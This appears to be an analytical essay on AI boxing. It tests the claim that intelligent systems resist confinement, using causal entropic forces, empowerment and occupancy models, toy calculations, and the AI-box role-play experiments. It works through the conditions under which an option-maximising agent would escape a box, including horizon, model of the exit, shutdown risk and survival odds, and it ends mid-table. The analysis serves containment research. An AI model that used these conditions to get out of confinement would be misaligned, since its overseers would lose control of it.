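# Would a capable AI resist being boxed, and can containment rest on its motives?

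## The claim that an AI would be antithetical to being boxed

AI boxing means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators choose. Researchers have proposed it as a precaution for systems that might become much more capable than people and whose goals nobody can vouch for. Whether it works depends on the strength of the box and on whether the system inside would try to get out. In 2013 the Harvard physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that any real intelligence would try. He told the science website io9, in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, that his theory "predicts that AIs may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed".

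In *Causal Entropic Forces*, published that spring, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) postulated a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which many different futures are still open. They measured this openness by causal path entropy, which is higher when the system could follow more paths from its present state within a fixed time (the horizon), and when probability is spread more evenly over those paths. In small mechanical simulations the force produced movements that look like balancing, tool use and cooperation, and they offered it as a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. The paper does not discuss confining AI systems, and the remark about boxes comes from the interview.

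Wissner-Gross arrived at the claim by reversing the usual story, in which engineers build a very intelligent machine and it then tries to take over the world. "We may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong," he told io9. The effort to control possible futures might come first, and intelligence might emerge from it. He made the same point in a TEDx talk (transcript titled *Alex Wissner-Gross*), adding that "intelligence doesn't like to get trapped". He told Inside Science, for *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), that intelligence is "a process that attempts to capture future histories". If he is right, a designer cannot build an intelligent machine that doesn't try to control possible futures, because intelligence consists of that effort.

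Wissner-Gross also described an earlier version of the balancing experiment, in which a simulated agent on a pogo stick could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down repeatedly in a particular way. He told io9 that "in some mathematical sense" this was "an early example of an AI trying to break out of a box".

The story is weak evidence, and he gave no detail of what broke. A simulator solves equations in small steps, and an odd enough motion can produce values that make no physical sense. An objective that rewards variety among futures would presumably score such values highly, because an agent that might turn up anywhere has many possible futures. If that is what happened, the agent stayed inside the simulation and reached a state that the program calculated wrongly. Anyone who relies on software to contain an AI should worry about faults of this kind. But an agent whose goal was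 to jump as high as possible might have found the same fault, so the episode isn't evidence of a special aversion to boxes.

### Two ways to keep a system in

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability), requires containment not only to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings but also to keep the testers' observations of it trustworthy.

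Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compared boxing to solitary confinement. He imagined a machine with no manipulators inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, perhaps in a concrete bunker. Its output would be limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". He preferred crude physical barriers to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

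*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that allowed no interaction at all would be good only for seeing whether the AI can break out. Any other use requires an open channel, through which the AI can affect the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) starts from the point that even behind a perfect barrier, an AI that answers questions acts through its answers. Containment therefore depends partly on the people who read them. Armstrong recounted role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who stood to earn $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts. Because his role required him to try, the experiments bear on how well gatekeepers resist persuasion, but not on whether an AI would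 attempt to escape.

Technical containment relies on physical, software or informational barriers that are meant to hold whatever the system wants, as a high fence holds a dog whether or not it wants to roam. Motive-based containment relies on the system having no reason, or no wish, to leave, like a dog that stays in an unfenced garden because its food and its people are there. Armstrong called the two approaches capability control and motivational control, and Conitzer still used that division in 2026. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) take a strictly technical approach and assume nothing about the AI's motives. They compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails.

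Wissner-Gross's claim is a threat to the unfenced garden. It is much less of a threat to the fence.

### Three readings of the claim

How serious the threat is depends on what he meant, and his words support at least three readings.

One reading treats the claim as a definition. Right after the remark about boxing, he suggested to io9 that one could redefine AGI as "a physical effect resulting from a process that tries to avoid being boxed". If the claim is a definition, no evidence could count against it. An AI that proved theorems, wrote software and ran a laboratory, but stayed in its box with the door open, would not count as intelligent. Its operators would still have everything they wanted from an intelligent system, and the definition would not help them judge whether the next system would stay too.

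The word "predicts" suggests something stronger: any sufficiently intelligent system will resist confinement, whatever its makers were aiming at. This is a claim about the world, and a counterexample could refute it. The counterexample would be a capable system that knew of a way out, had the means to take it, and left it alone. (It would also have to be clear that the system was not waiting for a better moment, which is hard to establish from outside.)

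The claim can also be read as a conditional. If a system's objective is to maximise causal path entropy, it will resist confinement if it can. This implies nothing about systems with other objectives, and the practical lesson would be to avoid building a system with this objective.

Wissner-Gross's later writing fits the conditional best. In *Engines Of Freedom*, his essay for Edge's 2015 annual question, he proposed designing machines "to maximize the future freedom of action of humanity rather than their own". If intelligence were by definition the pursuit of one's own freedom of action, such machines would be unintelligent, which he clearly did not intend. He must have thought that an intelligent system could have a different objective. He also speculated there that the circuit breakers that halt financial markets might one day develop into a central ability to cut AIs off from the outside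 world, so he had not given up on technical containment either.

### The argument, step by step

The prediction is the reading that would matter most for safety, and it needs an argument. The interview implies one:

1. Intelligence is causal entropy maximisation.
2. Systems that maximise causal entropy leave boxes.
3. So intelligent systems leave boxes.

The argument's form is valid if the opening line means that every intelligent system is a maximiser. But Wissner-Gross and Freer began with systems under a maximising force and observed behaviour that resembles intelligence, which shows at most that some maximisers act cleverly. The argument depends on the converse, that whatever acts cleverly is a maximiser, and support for that would have to come from people, animals and programs that nobody designed around causal entropy. Ball (2013), a science writer, defended the paper in *Stuck in the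 middle again* as interesting and sober. He placed it in a long tradition of "what if" physics, which asks how particles would behave under a law they may not in fact obey. Such work is respectable and can show that a simple rule is enough to produce some behaviour, but it can't show that the same rule is at work wherever the behaviour occurs.

Wissner-Gross offered one example from outside his own simulations, the board game Go. In the talk he said that the best Go programs try to maximise future options, but he told io9 that they choose the move that preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins". Future options and possible wins are different quantities, because counting wins presupposes a goal. A program that counted open continuations instead would have a reason to prolong a won game. The example fits better with Armstrong's assumption that "intelligence implies the ability to achieve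 goals", which doesn't specify what the goals are.

Wissner-Gross said in the talk that an agent might pursue a narrow goal for the sake of the options that success brings, just as people go through a tunnel to reach the many places beyond it or tie up money in an investment to have more of it later. This lets him keep equating intelligence with maximising future freedom, but it weakens the claim that a maximiser would leave its box. If accepting a constraint now can count as maximising freedom later, so can staying in a box, since an AI that its operators trust may eventually get wider permissions. He came close to granting this when io9 asked whether such an AI would be friendly, saying that cooperation should emerge where it opens up more futures than competition does.

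A system that maximises its future freedom of action leaves its box only if several conditions hold. Its model of the world has to include the outside as reachable. Its time horizon has to be long enough to cover both the escape and what comes after. The attempt must not carry too high a risk of shutdown, because a system that has been shut down has no future options. The force also has to push the system towards the wall of the box, which has to be calculated and can't be inferred from the phrase "freedom of action".

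The interview also suggests another argument for the prediction, one that would cover systems built for quite different purposes. An AI that rewrites its own code moves through the space of possible programs, and Wissner-Gross thought it conceivable that causal entropy maximisation "might represent a fixed point" of that movement. A program with this objective would then rewrite itself into another program with the same objective. But the prediction would also need self-improving systems with other objectives to be drawn to this one, and he gave no argument that they would be. A fixed point need not attract anything. A ball balanced on a hilltop is at a fixed point, but balls lower down don't roll up to it. A system that preserved some other goal through every rewrite would also be at a fixed point.

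Conitzer considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, as a failsafe in case it turns out more capable than expected. Shutdown is about the worst state for a system that maximises its future options, so if an intelligent system could have shutdown as its goal, intelligence is not causal entropy maximisation. However, the design is only a proposal, and Conitzer warns that a trained system may not straightforwardly pursue the objective its makers gave it.

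Whether intelligence and motivation are separable is still disputed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, lists this question among the points that divide optimists and pessimists. Five of the speakers it covers hold that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence, so a designed system would lack it. Four others tie motivation to intelligence as closely as Wissner-Gross does but reach the opposite conclusion, that a truly intelligent system would reason about human values and have no single-minded catastrophic goals. Wissner-Gross's conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to entropy. Freedom of action helps with many ordinary goals (the thesis of instrumental convergence), and a system might resist confinement for that reason alone.

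Even if both premises hold, they don't show that an AI would leave its box. They concern what a system is inclined to do, and a maximiser can't leave if it can't get past the barrier. But the argument could rule out motive-based containment. If every intelligent system wants to escape confinement, it is pointless to look for a design that doesn't. That would be a considerable loss, since Armstrong thought capability control was already fairly well understood and saw the main room for improvement in motives.

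If the conclusion that every intelligent system would resist being boxed is false, then some possible intelligent system would not resist. Motive-based containment would therefore be possible, but it would still be unproven for any actual system. It would remain open whether anyone knows how to build such a system, and whether a particular AI that has shown no resistance is one.

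## How a causal entropic force works and what it does at a wall

Wissner-Gross and Freer built their causal entropic force by extending the entropic force, which physicists already knew. Many everyday forces come from stored energy, as when a bent steel spring snaps back. An entropic force arises because a system moving at random tends toward the kind of state that can occur in the most ways. A polymer, which is a long chain molecule, can crumple in a vast number of ways but has only one fully stretched shape. Heat moves its links at random, so it almost always ends up crumpled. Anyone who holds the two ends apart will feel them pull together, even though the links don't attract each other.

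The general formula for an entropic force is $F = T\,\nabla S$. The entropy $S$ measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see from outside. If all the arrangements are equally likely, $S$ is the logarithm of their number, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant $k_B$, which converts temperature into energy. The gradient $\nabla S$ gives the direction in which $S$ rises fastest and how steeply it rises. $T$ is the temperature, and the force grows with it because molecules in hotter surroundings collide harder.

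An ordinary entropic force can pull a molecule out of confinement. In 2002 Turner, Cabodi and Craighead placed strands of DNA among tiny pillars, which limit the shapes a strand can take, next to an area without pillars. Once one end of a strand reached into the open area, the whole strand followed. Hornischer (2015), a master's thesis also titled *Causal Entropic Forces* like the 2013 paper, checked simulations of the causal version against this experiment, and they reproduced its general pattern. The open area pulls on a strand only if it is within the strand's reach.

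### From arrangements to futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with possible futures. They took every path the system might follow over a fixed time, grouped the paths by starting point, and asked how varied each group is. The answer is the causal path entropy:

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

$X$ is the system's present state, $\tau$ is the horizon, and $x(t)$ is a single path starting at $x(0)$. $\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))$ is the probability that the system follows this path from that start, allowing for everything its surroundings might do. The integral over $\mathcal{D}x(t)$ is a sum over all paths. The result is large when many paths each have a small probability, and zero when only one path is possible.

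The force then has the same form as before:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

$X_0$ marks the present state, where the slope applies. $T_c$, the causal path temperature, is a dial that sets how strongly the force acts, and no thermometer would show it. (Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, pointed out that the main relations had already appeared in a simpler model in 2004.)

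A program can estimate the force by trial runs. It starts many simulated copies of the system from the present state, gives each a random first kick, and lets random noise move it until the time horizon. Then it averages the first kicks, giving more weight to those that led to more varied futures, and pushes the simulated object in the resulting direction. Hornischer typically used 5,000 trial paths for each step. The program does all the forecasting, so the object itself could be a plain disc. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that a real agent might do the sampling internally, using a learned model of the world.

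A causal entropic force disappears in three limits. The first is when the dynamics are the same everywhere, because no place then offers more possible futures than another. The second is when the time horizon shrinks to zero. The third is when the system and its surroundings are deterministic, since each starting point then has exactly one future. The first limit matters most for confinement, because it means the force does nothing in empty, unbounded space and needs an obstacle or some other unevenness to act.

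Even where the force exists, it may have little effect. In their simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer saw non-trivial behaviour when two conditions held. The energy scale of the force, $k_B T_c$, had to exceed that of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift a hanging pole. The horizon also had to exceed the system's natural time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle.

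### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. In another, a pole hung from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explained that an upright pole can swing to any other angle using little energy. A pole that spun continuously would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which leaves fewer possible motions.

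The other two simulations imitated tests that researchers give to animals. In the tool-use test, a large disc represented the animal, and two small discs represented the tool and the food. The food was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large disc. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, the tool knocked the food loose, and the large disc could then push the food about. In the cooperation test, two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a handle on the same string. They could bring a third disc within reach only by pulling at the same time. Each disc followed its own causal entropic force, and the two lined up and pulled in sync.

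These results depend on the program measuring the diversity of paths over everything in the simulated world, including objects the force doesn't act on. Freeing the food disc raises the total because the food disc's own movements count. The large disc frees it from inside an enclosure that the large disc itself never leaves. None of the four simulations gives the object under the force a way out of its own enclosure, so they can't show directly what such an object does when it has one.

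### At the wall

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, a particle in a box moves away from the walls. They gave paths that run outside the allowed region a probability of zero, so a wall removes possible futures. A particle beside a wall has lost many of the paths it would have had in the open, and a particle at the centre has lost the fewest. The remark that AIs are "antithetical to being boxed" suggests the opposite behaviour, in which something pushes against its walls.

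An ordinary gas, by contrast, pushes outward on its container. *Anomalous contribution to galactic rotation curves due to stochastic spacetime* (2024) uses a gas in a box with a piston as a standard example of an entropic force, in which the gas slowly pushes the piston out as it spreads. This happens because the gas has more possible arrangements when the piston is further out. The causal entropic particle could also gain from a larger box, but it cannot move the walls in this simulation, so its best position is where they interfere with it least.

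A small example shows how this works. A walker moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. At every step it can go left, go right or stay where it is, but it can't step into a wall. If all $N$ allowed paths are equally likely, each has probability $1/N$, and the formula for path entropy reduces to $k_B \ln N$. We can then compare entropies by counting paths.

With a horizon of three steps, a walker has 13 possible paths from cell 1, 22 from cell 2, 25 from the middle cell, 22 from cell 4 and 13 from cell 5. A walker that always moves towards the cell with more possible paths goes to the middle and stays there.

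Now suppose the wall beyond cell 5 is replaced by a one-way door into a large hall, where the walker has ten options at every step. From cell 5 the walker can step left, stay, or go through the door. The table gives the number of paths from each cell for several cases.

| Corridor and horizon | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, three steps | 13 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |
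| Door to the hall, one step | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Door to the hall, two steps | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Door to the hall, three steps | 13 | 22 | 26 | 34 | 125 |
| Door to a shutdown, three steps | 13 | 22 | 26 | 25 | 17 |

With a three-step horizon, the door pulls a walker from anywhere in the corridor. The number of paths rises at each cell on the way to cell 5, and most of the 125 paths from there run through the hall. With a one-step horizon, the door has no pull, because cell 5 offers three moves, the same as cells 2, 3 and 4, and the further options in the hall lie beyond the horizon. With a two-step horizon, the pull reaches only part of the way. A walker in cell 4 heads for the door, while a walker in the middle does equally well by staying put or moving one cell towards it.

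The case of the shutdown replaces the hall with a trap that freezes the walker for good. A frozen walker has only one future, in which nothing happens, and the middle cell is best again. An AI that expected its operators to notice an escape and switch it off at once would be in a similar position. (If it thought it had a fair chance of getting away, the answer would depend on that chance and on how much more the outside offered.)

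Leaving can also take too much energy. Between cells 4 and 5 the path entropy rises by $k_B \ln(125/34)$, so the force can do work of about $1.3\,k_B T_c$ over that step. If crossing a raised sill at the door takes more energy than this, the walker will stop short of it, even though it would have far more options on the other side. The strength condition from the simulations also applies here.

Finally, the walker will head for the door only if its model includes the door. If its model shows a wall beyond cell 5, it will count the paths of a closed corridor, go to the middle, and stay there even though the real door is open. The theory thus predicts that an agent will try to leave only if its model includes a way out, the way out is within its horizon, and the extra futures are worth more to it than what it gives up by leaving.

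### A small room joined to a large one

Hornischer tested something close to this on a two-dimensional lattice. A particle started in a room of 5 by 5 cells, joined by a narrow passage to a room of 21 by 21. At each step the program generated 50,000 random trial paths, added up how many cells they covered, and moved the particle in the direction with the largest total.

With a horizon of one step, the particle wandered at random and always got out eventually, however long the passage was. With slightly longer horizons, it stayed in the small room for the whole simulation unless the passage was very short. It avoided the cramped passage because the large room lay beyond its horizon. With longer horizons still, the particle left quickly, taking few more steps than the shortest route requires.

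As the random walker shows, a system with no objective may leave an unlocked box by accident. An entropy maximiser with a short horizon stays in more reliably than a system that moves at random, so the objective can help confinement over some range of horizons.

A longer horizon doesn't always lead to an exit, either. In a continuous-space version with a long passage and a long horizon, the particle entered the passage and stopped there. Its trial paths covered both rooms, and the position the program measured as most open was near the middle of the whole system. When Hornischer made the outer room infinitely large, the particle always came out.

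A similar complication arises in a single closed room, where the particle's position depends on what the program counts. When Hornischer counted possible paths, a particle with a long horizon settled at the centre. When the program instead counted how many cells the paths covered, the particle in a 5 by 5 room tended towards the centre at a horizon of about 10 steps but stayed close to the walls at 40. This is probably because a long path from the centre tends to cross itself, while one from a corner has more unexplored ground ahead. At much longer horizons, every path covers nearly the whole room whichever way it starts, so the walls have no influence and the particle wanders at random.

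### Does the force exist at all?

Kappen (2018), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argued that the force should be zero in the published examples. The argument divides time into short steps. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties added at each step. In the examples, each step adds a random kick from a bell-curve distribution. The uncertainty this adds depends only on the width of the curve, which is the same wherever the system is. Every step therefore adds the same amount, so the total is the same from every starting point and its slope is zero.

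If this is right, the theory gives no reason for the cart to raise its pole, because the futures of a hanging pole and an upright one differ in content but are equally uncertain. On Kappen's analysis, the formula doesn't measure the extra options that people might well say an upright pole has.

Shrinking the time steps to zero doesn't help, because the entropy of a path then becomes infinite. Kappen noted that measuring it relative to some standard motion would give a finite quantity that varies from place to place and might produce a force. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify a standard motion.

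Walls can still make the path entropy vary with position if they absorb whatever hits them, because probability is then lost near the edges. In that case, Kappen wrote, the behaviour would come entirely from the interaction with the walls. But he understood all the published examples to use elastic collisions, in which a particle bounces off without losing energy. He regarded a bouncing path as the mirror image of one that continues straight on, and concluded that bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged.

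This last step is open to question, and we can check it with the corridor. This time the door is closed again and the rule at the walls is different. At each step the walker gets a kick to the left, a kick to the right or no kick, with equal probability, and a kick into a wall leaves it where it is. If every sequence of kicks counts as a separate path, there are 27 three-step paths from every cell, so the force is zero, as Kappen concluded.

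But suppose that only the walker's positions count. In cell 1, a kick into the wall and no kick have the same result, so two paths merge into one. This loss of variety happens only at the walls. Over three steps, the path entropies for paths starting in cells 1 to 5 are 2.27, 2.99, 3.19, 2.99 and 2.27, in units of $k_B$, so the walls again repel the walker even though they absorb nothing.

The same thing happens in continuous space. When a particle touching a wall is about to receive a random kick, half the possible kicks would take it through the wall. It bounces off instead, and lands where another kick could have taken it directly. This folds the bell curve of possible positions in half, which lowers its entropy by $k_B \ln 2$. Less of the curve folds over further from the wall, so the loss is smaller there, and a particle that avoids the loss moves inwards.

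Kappen's mirror argument works if the record of a path includes momentum as well as position. A particle that went to the wall and came back has travelled further in the same time than one that arrived directly, so it's moving faster. This difference in speed keeps the two paths from merging, unless the particle starts exactly at the wall. Wissner-Gross and Freer defined paths by both position and momentum, which supports Kappen. But they calculated the probability of a single short step using a bell curve in position alone. A bell curve also extends through any wall, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that paths through walls have probability zero.

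Kappen allowed an exception when some variables are unobserved, because the sum over steps then no longer holds. He thought this exception might explain tool use and cooperation, but not the particle in the box or the cart and pole. But if a program ignores momentum, momentum is an unobserved variable, and the exception could also cover the particle in the box.

In Hornischer's simulations, the effect of a wall depended on whether the diversity of futures was estimated from the spread of trial paths in position or in momentum. The spread in position usually shrinks near a wall, so the particle moves away, although it is weakly attracted in a narrow zone very close to the wall. The spread in momentum grows near a wall, because each bounce reverses the motion and scatters the values, so the unmodified force would pull the particle towards the wall. Hornischer reversed the sign of the force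 to make walls repel, and used the reversed version for the continuous simulations of the two rooms. This makes those simulations weaker evidence for the original theory, though the problem may lie in using spread as a stand-in for path entropy. The lattice version needed no reversal, and it also showed particles with short time horizons staying and those with long ones leaving.

The pull of the door matters more for confinement than the push of the walls, and Kappen's objection does not remove it. If every kick is still counted separately, including kicks into the closed wall at cell 1, but the door to the hall is open again, the three-step counts for cells 1 to 5 become 27, 27, 27, 34 and 125. The preference for the middle is gone, but cells 4 and 5 still have an advantage. Kappen's proof doesn't apply here because it requires the randomness to be the same everywhere, and a step in the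 hall has ten possible outcomes while a step in the corridor has three.

If the door led instead to an endless corridor with three options at each step, every cell would have 27 paths and there would be no force toward the door. On this way of counting, an agent is drawn out only if the outside offers more options at each step than the inside, however much more space it has. That would often be true for an AI with a text window inside the box and internet access outside it, but it depends on the two environments and has to be checked for each box.

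### Is this what intelligence is?

All this applies only to systems that maximise causal path entropy. To extend it to AI in general, Wissner-Gross needs the premise that intelligence is causal entropy maximisation. Soon after the paper appeared, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked both the physics and the premise in a New Yorker article, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013). They called the physics "make-believe". Over time, a real gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box rather than drawn to the centre, and a real cart doesn't balance a pole unaided.

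They are right about gases and carts, but this is only a limited problem. Ball defended the paper as "what if" physics and added that there were some reasons for choosing this rule. Physicists already use quantum electrodynamics to calculate how light travels by combining all its possible paths, and others had used the maximum production of entropy in the present moment as a principle for systems out of equilibrium. An AI designer could also program the rule into a machine even if no particle obeys it. The question for safety is whether every intelligent system must behave as if the force acted on it, even if the force doesn't exist in nature.

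Marcus and Davis had a better objection, arguing that the simulations were handpicked. The tool-use puzzle was set up so that the large disc had the most options once it could touch the food, and a rule that maximises options was therefore bound to favour getting the food. An ape's preferences are more specific. If it is offered grapes or cucumber, it takes the grapes rather than holding back to keep both choices open. People also deliberately reduce their options when they marry, which isn't a sign that they lack intelligence.

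Marriage is the weaker example, because Wissner-Gross can answer it as he explained narrow goals in general, by saying that some commitments open up more options later. The ape's preference for grapes is harder for him to explain. Either food would keep the ape alive and free to act, so the number of open futures hardly explains why it prefers one. A defender could perhaps say that the extra sugar lets the ape roam further, but Marcus and Davis had anticipated this kind of reply. They complained that the theory can be saved only by "making different stories about what counts as an option" in each situation.

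Their complaint applies directly to boxes. Suppose the middle cell of the corridor with the open door contains some books, so that there are ten different ways of staying there. With the same three-step horizon and no moves into walls, the numbers of paths from the five cells are now 22, 148, 1,295, 160 and 134. The middle cell has by far the most, and even a walker standing at the door turns back, although the door and the hall haven't changed. If the designer decides that reading one book is the same as reading another, the ten ways of staying become one and the walker leaves. Because the theory leaves this choice to the designer, it can't predict in general that intelligent systems will resist confinement.

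The simulations are also weak evidence for the premise because other processes can produce behaviour that looks organised. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated walkers that move at random on a grid, avoid collisions, and stop for as long as they touch at least two others. They have no foresight, yet they gather into long chains, and a connected cluster spans the grid once they occupy about 46 per cent of it, compared with about 59 per cent if they are scattered at random. The stopping rule helps clusters to grow, but an observer who saw only the finished pattern might well mistake it for the result of planning. Likewise, a disc that knocks another disc into a tube may appear to solve the same problem as an ape without doing what the ape does.

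Ball's defence was only partial. After watching the promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, he found its claims "rather over the top". According to the video, the software had reproduced complex human behaviour and earned money on the stock market without being instructed to do so. Ball asked whether it had made real money or had merely done reasonably well in a simple simulated market. He also noted that the paper itself contained little about real intelligence.

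Wissner-Gross told Marcus and Davis by email that causal entropic forces were a useful new model "for explaining sophisticated intelligent behavior" in people and animals. Ball thought this could mean either that the force underlies such behaviour or that it offers a simple way of thinking about it, much as simple mechanical models can produce something like walking on two legs. The claim would support a prediction about AI only if the force underlies the behaviour.

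Davis attributed part of the disagreement to differences between disciplines. He told Ball that physicists admire a short equation that yields a rough likeness of intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones do. He and Marcus held the theory to the second standard and saw no reason to take it seriously until it could compete with other AI methods. The most capable AI systems built since then have learned mainly by predicting text and earning rewards on tasks, not by maximizing causal path entropy. Such training could conceivably still produce systems that keep their options open, but showing this would take evidence about those systems themselves.

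*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) offers an alternative to path entropy as a physical definition of intelligence. It divides the useful physical work a system does on its surroundings by the amount of information the system irreversibly processes in doing so. The definition is deliberately neutral about how the system makes its decisions. A machine that did a great deal of work inside a sealed laboratory while irreversibly processing very little information would score highly, whether or not it preferred to have more futures open to it.

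## Other agents that keep their options open, and which boxes they would leave

Causal path entropy is one of several ways to measure how well an agent keeps its options open. Three related theories, empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle and active inference, also try to explain purposeful behaviour without rewards set by somebody else. The theories disagree about which boxes an agent would leave, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence as such resists confinement. Comparing them helps to isolate the part of an objective that makes an agent try to leave.

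### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n$, and $n$ steps later its sensors receive an observation $O$. Empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;O\mid s), \qquad I(A^n;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid A^n)$$

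$I$ is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. It equals the variety of possible observations, $H(O)$, minus the part the actions don't control. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do from here, whatever it goes on to do. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. For example, an agent with four moves that lead to four different known places has two bits of empowerment.

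In the closed five-cell corridor with a three-step horizon, a walker can reach four cells from either end and all five from cells 2, 3 and 4. An empowerment maximiser therefore has no preference among the three inner cells, while a maximiser of causal path entropy goes to the middle. The ten books also stop attracting the empowerment maximiser if its sensors register only its position, because reading any of them leaves it in the same cell. If the sensors register which book it has read, the books count as separate options again. The designer still has to decide what counts as an option, which was Marcus and Davis's complaint, but now does so by choosing the sensors.

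The two measures differ more sharply when outcomes are random. Suppose a wind in the hall beyond the door carries the walker to a random spot whatever it does. Its possible futures there are varied, so path entropy is high, but it controls none of them, so its empowerment is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, pointed out that an agent driven by empowerment will also avoid a place that seems noisy only because the agent hasn't explored it enough to predict what happens there. This could keep an agent in a box if it knew little about the outside, although they added that exploring would give it more empowerment in the long run.

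One of their own experiments comes close to a breakout. They placed an agent in the smaller part of a 5 by 6 by 5 world of blocks, divided by a stream of lava that kills on contact. At every turn, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions for each action it could take, counted the locations these reached, and took the action with the highest count. It usually picked up a block of earth, set it down over the stream and crossed to the larger part, though nobody had given it the goal of crossing. It also avoided the lava without any penalty for dying, because a dead agent can't affect anything and so has no empowerment.

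In another of their worlds, the agent could dig down but couldn't climb back up, and it usually stayed where it was. Its empowerment estimate already included all the places it could reach by digging, and digging would have cut it off from the places above. A flying agent in the same world cleared away the blocks beneath it, which were only obstacles to it, and then stayed near the middle. An empowerment maximiser might therefore damage the walls of a box even if it didn't intend to go far.

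### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents act to make their future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. They called this the maximum occupancy principle. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state, is

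$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]$$

$H(A\mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time $t$, and $H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the entropy of the world's response. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so it acts as a horizon. Entropy is the only measure that meets three conditions proposed in the paper as reasonable: rarer paths count for more, the measure is smooth, and the total over a path is the sum over its steps.

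Empowerment rewards an agent for having options, while occupancy rewards it for using them. This difference mattered in an experiment with four connected rooms, each 5 by 5 cells with food in one corner. An agent could choose from up to nine moves at each step, used one unit of energy per step, could store at most 100, and died at zero. With action entropy only ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$), the occupancy agent built up its energy and moved through all four rooms, visiting every cell unless the food was meagre. When its energy ran low, it went straight to the food, with little or no randomness.

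Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the occupancy agent with an agent rewarded for staying alive, plus a very small bonus for food. To vary this second agent's behaviour too, they made it act at random 45 per cent of the time, the level at which it survived as long as the occupancy agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which always moved at random, died before it had seen much of the arena. In the same rooms, an empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, which was far enough to consider the other rooms. The doorways were open, but it went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

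Only the agent with an ordinary reward and the agent that valued control stayed put. This was just one small world, and its rooms were all alike, so the reward-seeking agent had nothing to gain by moving. But the result shows that an agent that prefers to have options won't necessarily go through an open door.

In a variant, moves in one room had random results. An agent with $\beta$ above zero gains from such randomness, and the room did attract agents with a low discount factor. Agents with a higher discount factor spent less time there, because an agent that can't control its movements can't reliably get to food. So the same room can attract or repel agents with the same weights, depending on how far ahead they look.

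In another experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that blocked its randomly moving pet but not the agent itself. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta=0$ and nearly always with $\beta=1$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues described this as a basic form of altruism, but the formula doesn't include the pet's welfare. The agent gains because a pet with more room is harder to predict. An agent with this objective that guarded another system's box would have a reason to open it.

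### A safe box and a risky outside

A simple calculation shows when an occupancy agent prefers a box. Take action entropy only and a discount of 0.9. Inside the box the agent always has three actions and nothing threatens it. It does best to choose evenly among them, which earns $\ln 3$ per step, so the box is worth

$$V_{\text{box}}=\frac{\ln 3}{1-0.9}\approx 11.0$$

Outside it has nine actions, but at each step it survives only with probability $s$, and death is worth nothing:

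$$V_{\text{out}}=\frac{\ln 9}{1-0.9\,s}$$

A perfectly safe outside is worth about 22.0, twice as much as the box. The agent does better by leaving only if $s$ exceeds about 0.89. It will therefore accept a fairly dangerous outside to gain six more actions, as long as the outside kills it on no more than about one step in nine.

The operators can move this threshold by changing the box.

| Box | Discount | Value of the box | Leaving pays if survival per step outside exceeds |
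|---|---|---|---|
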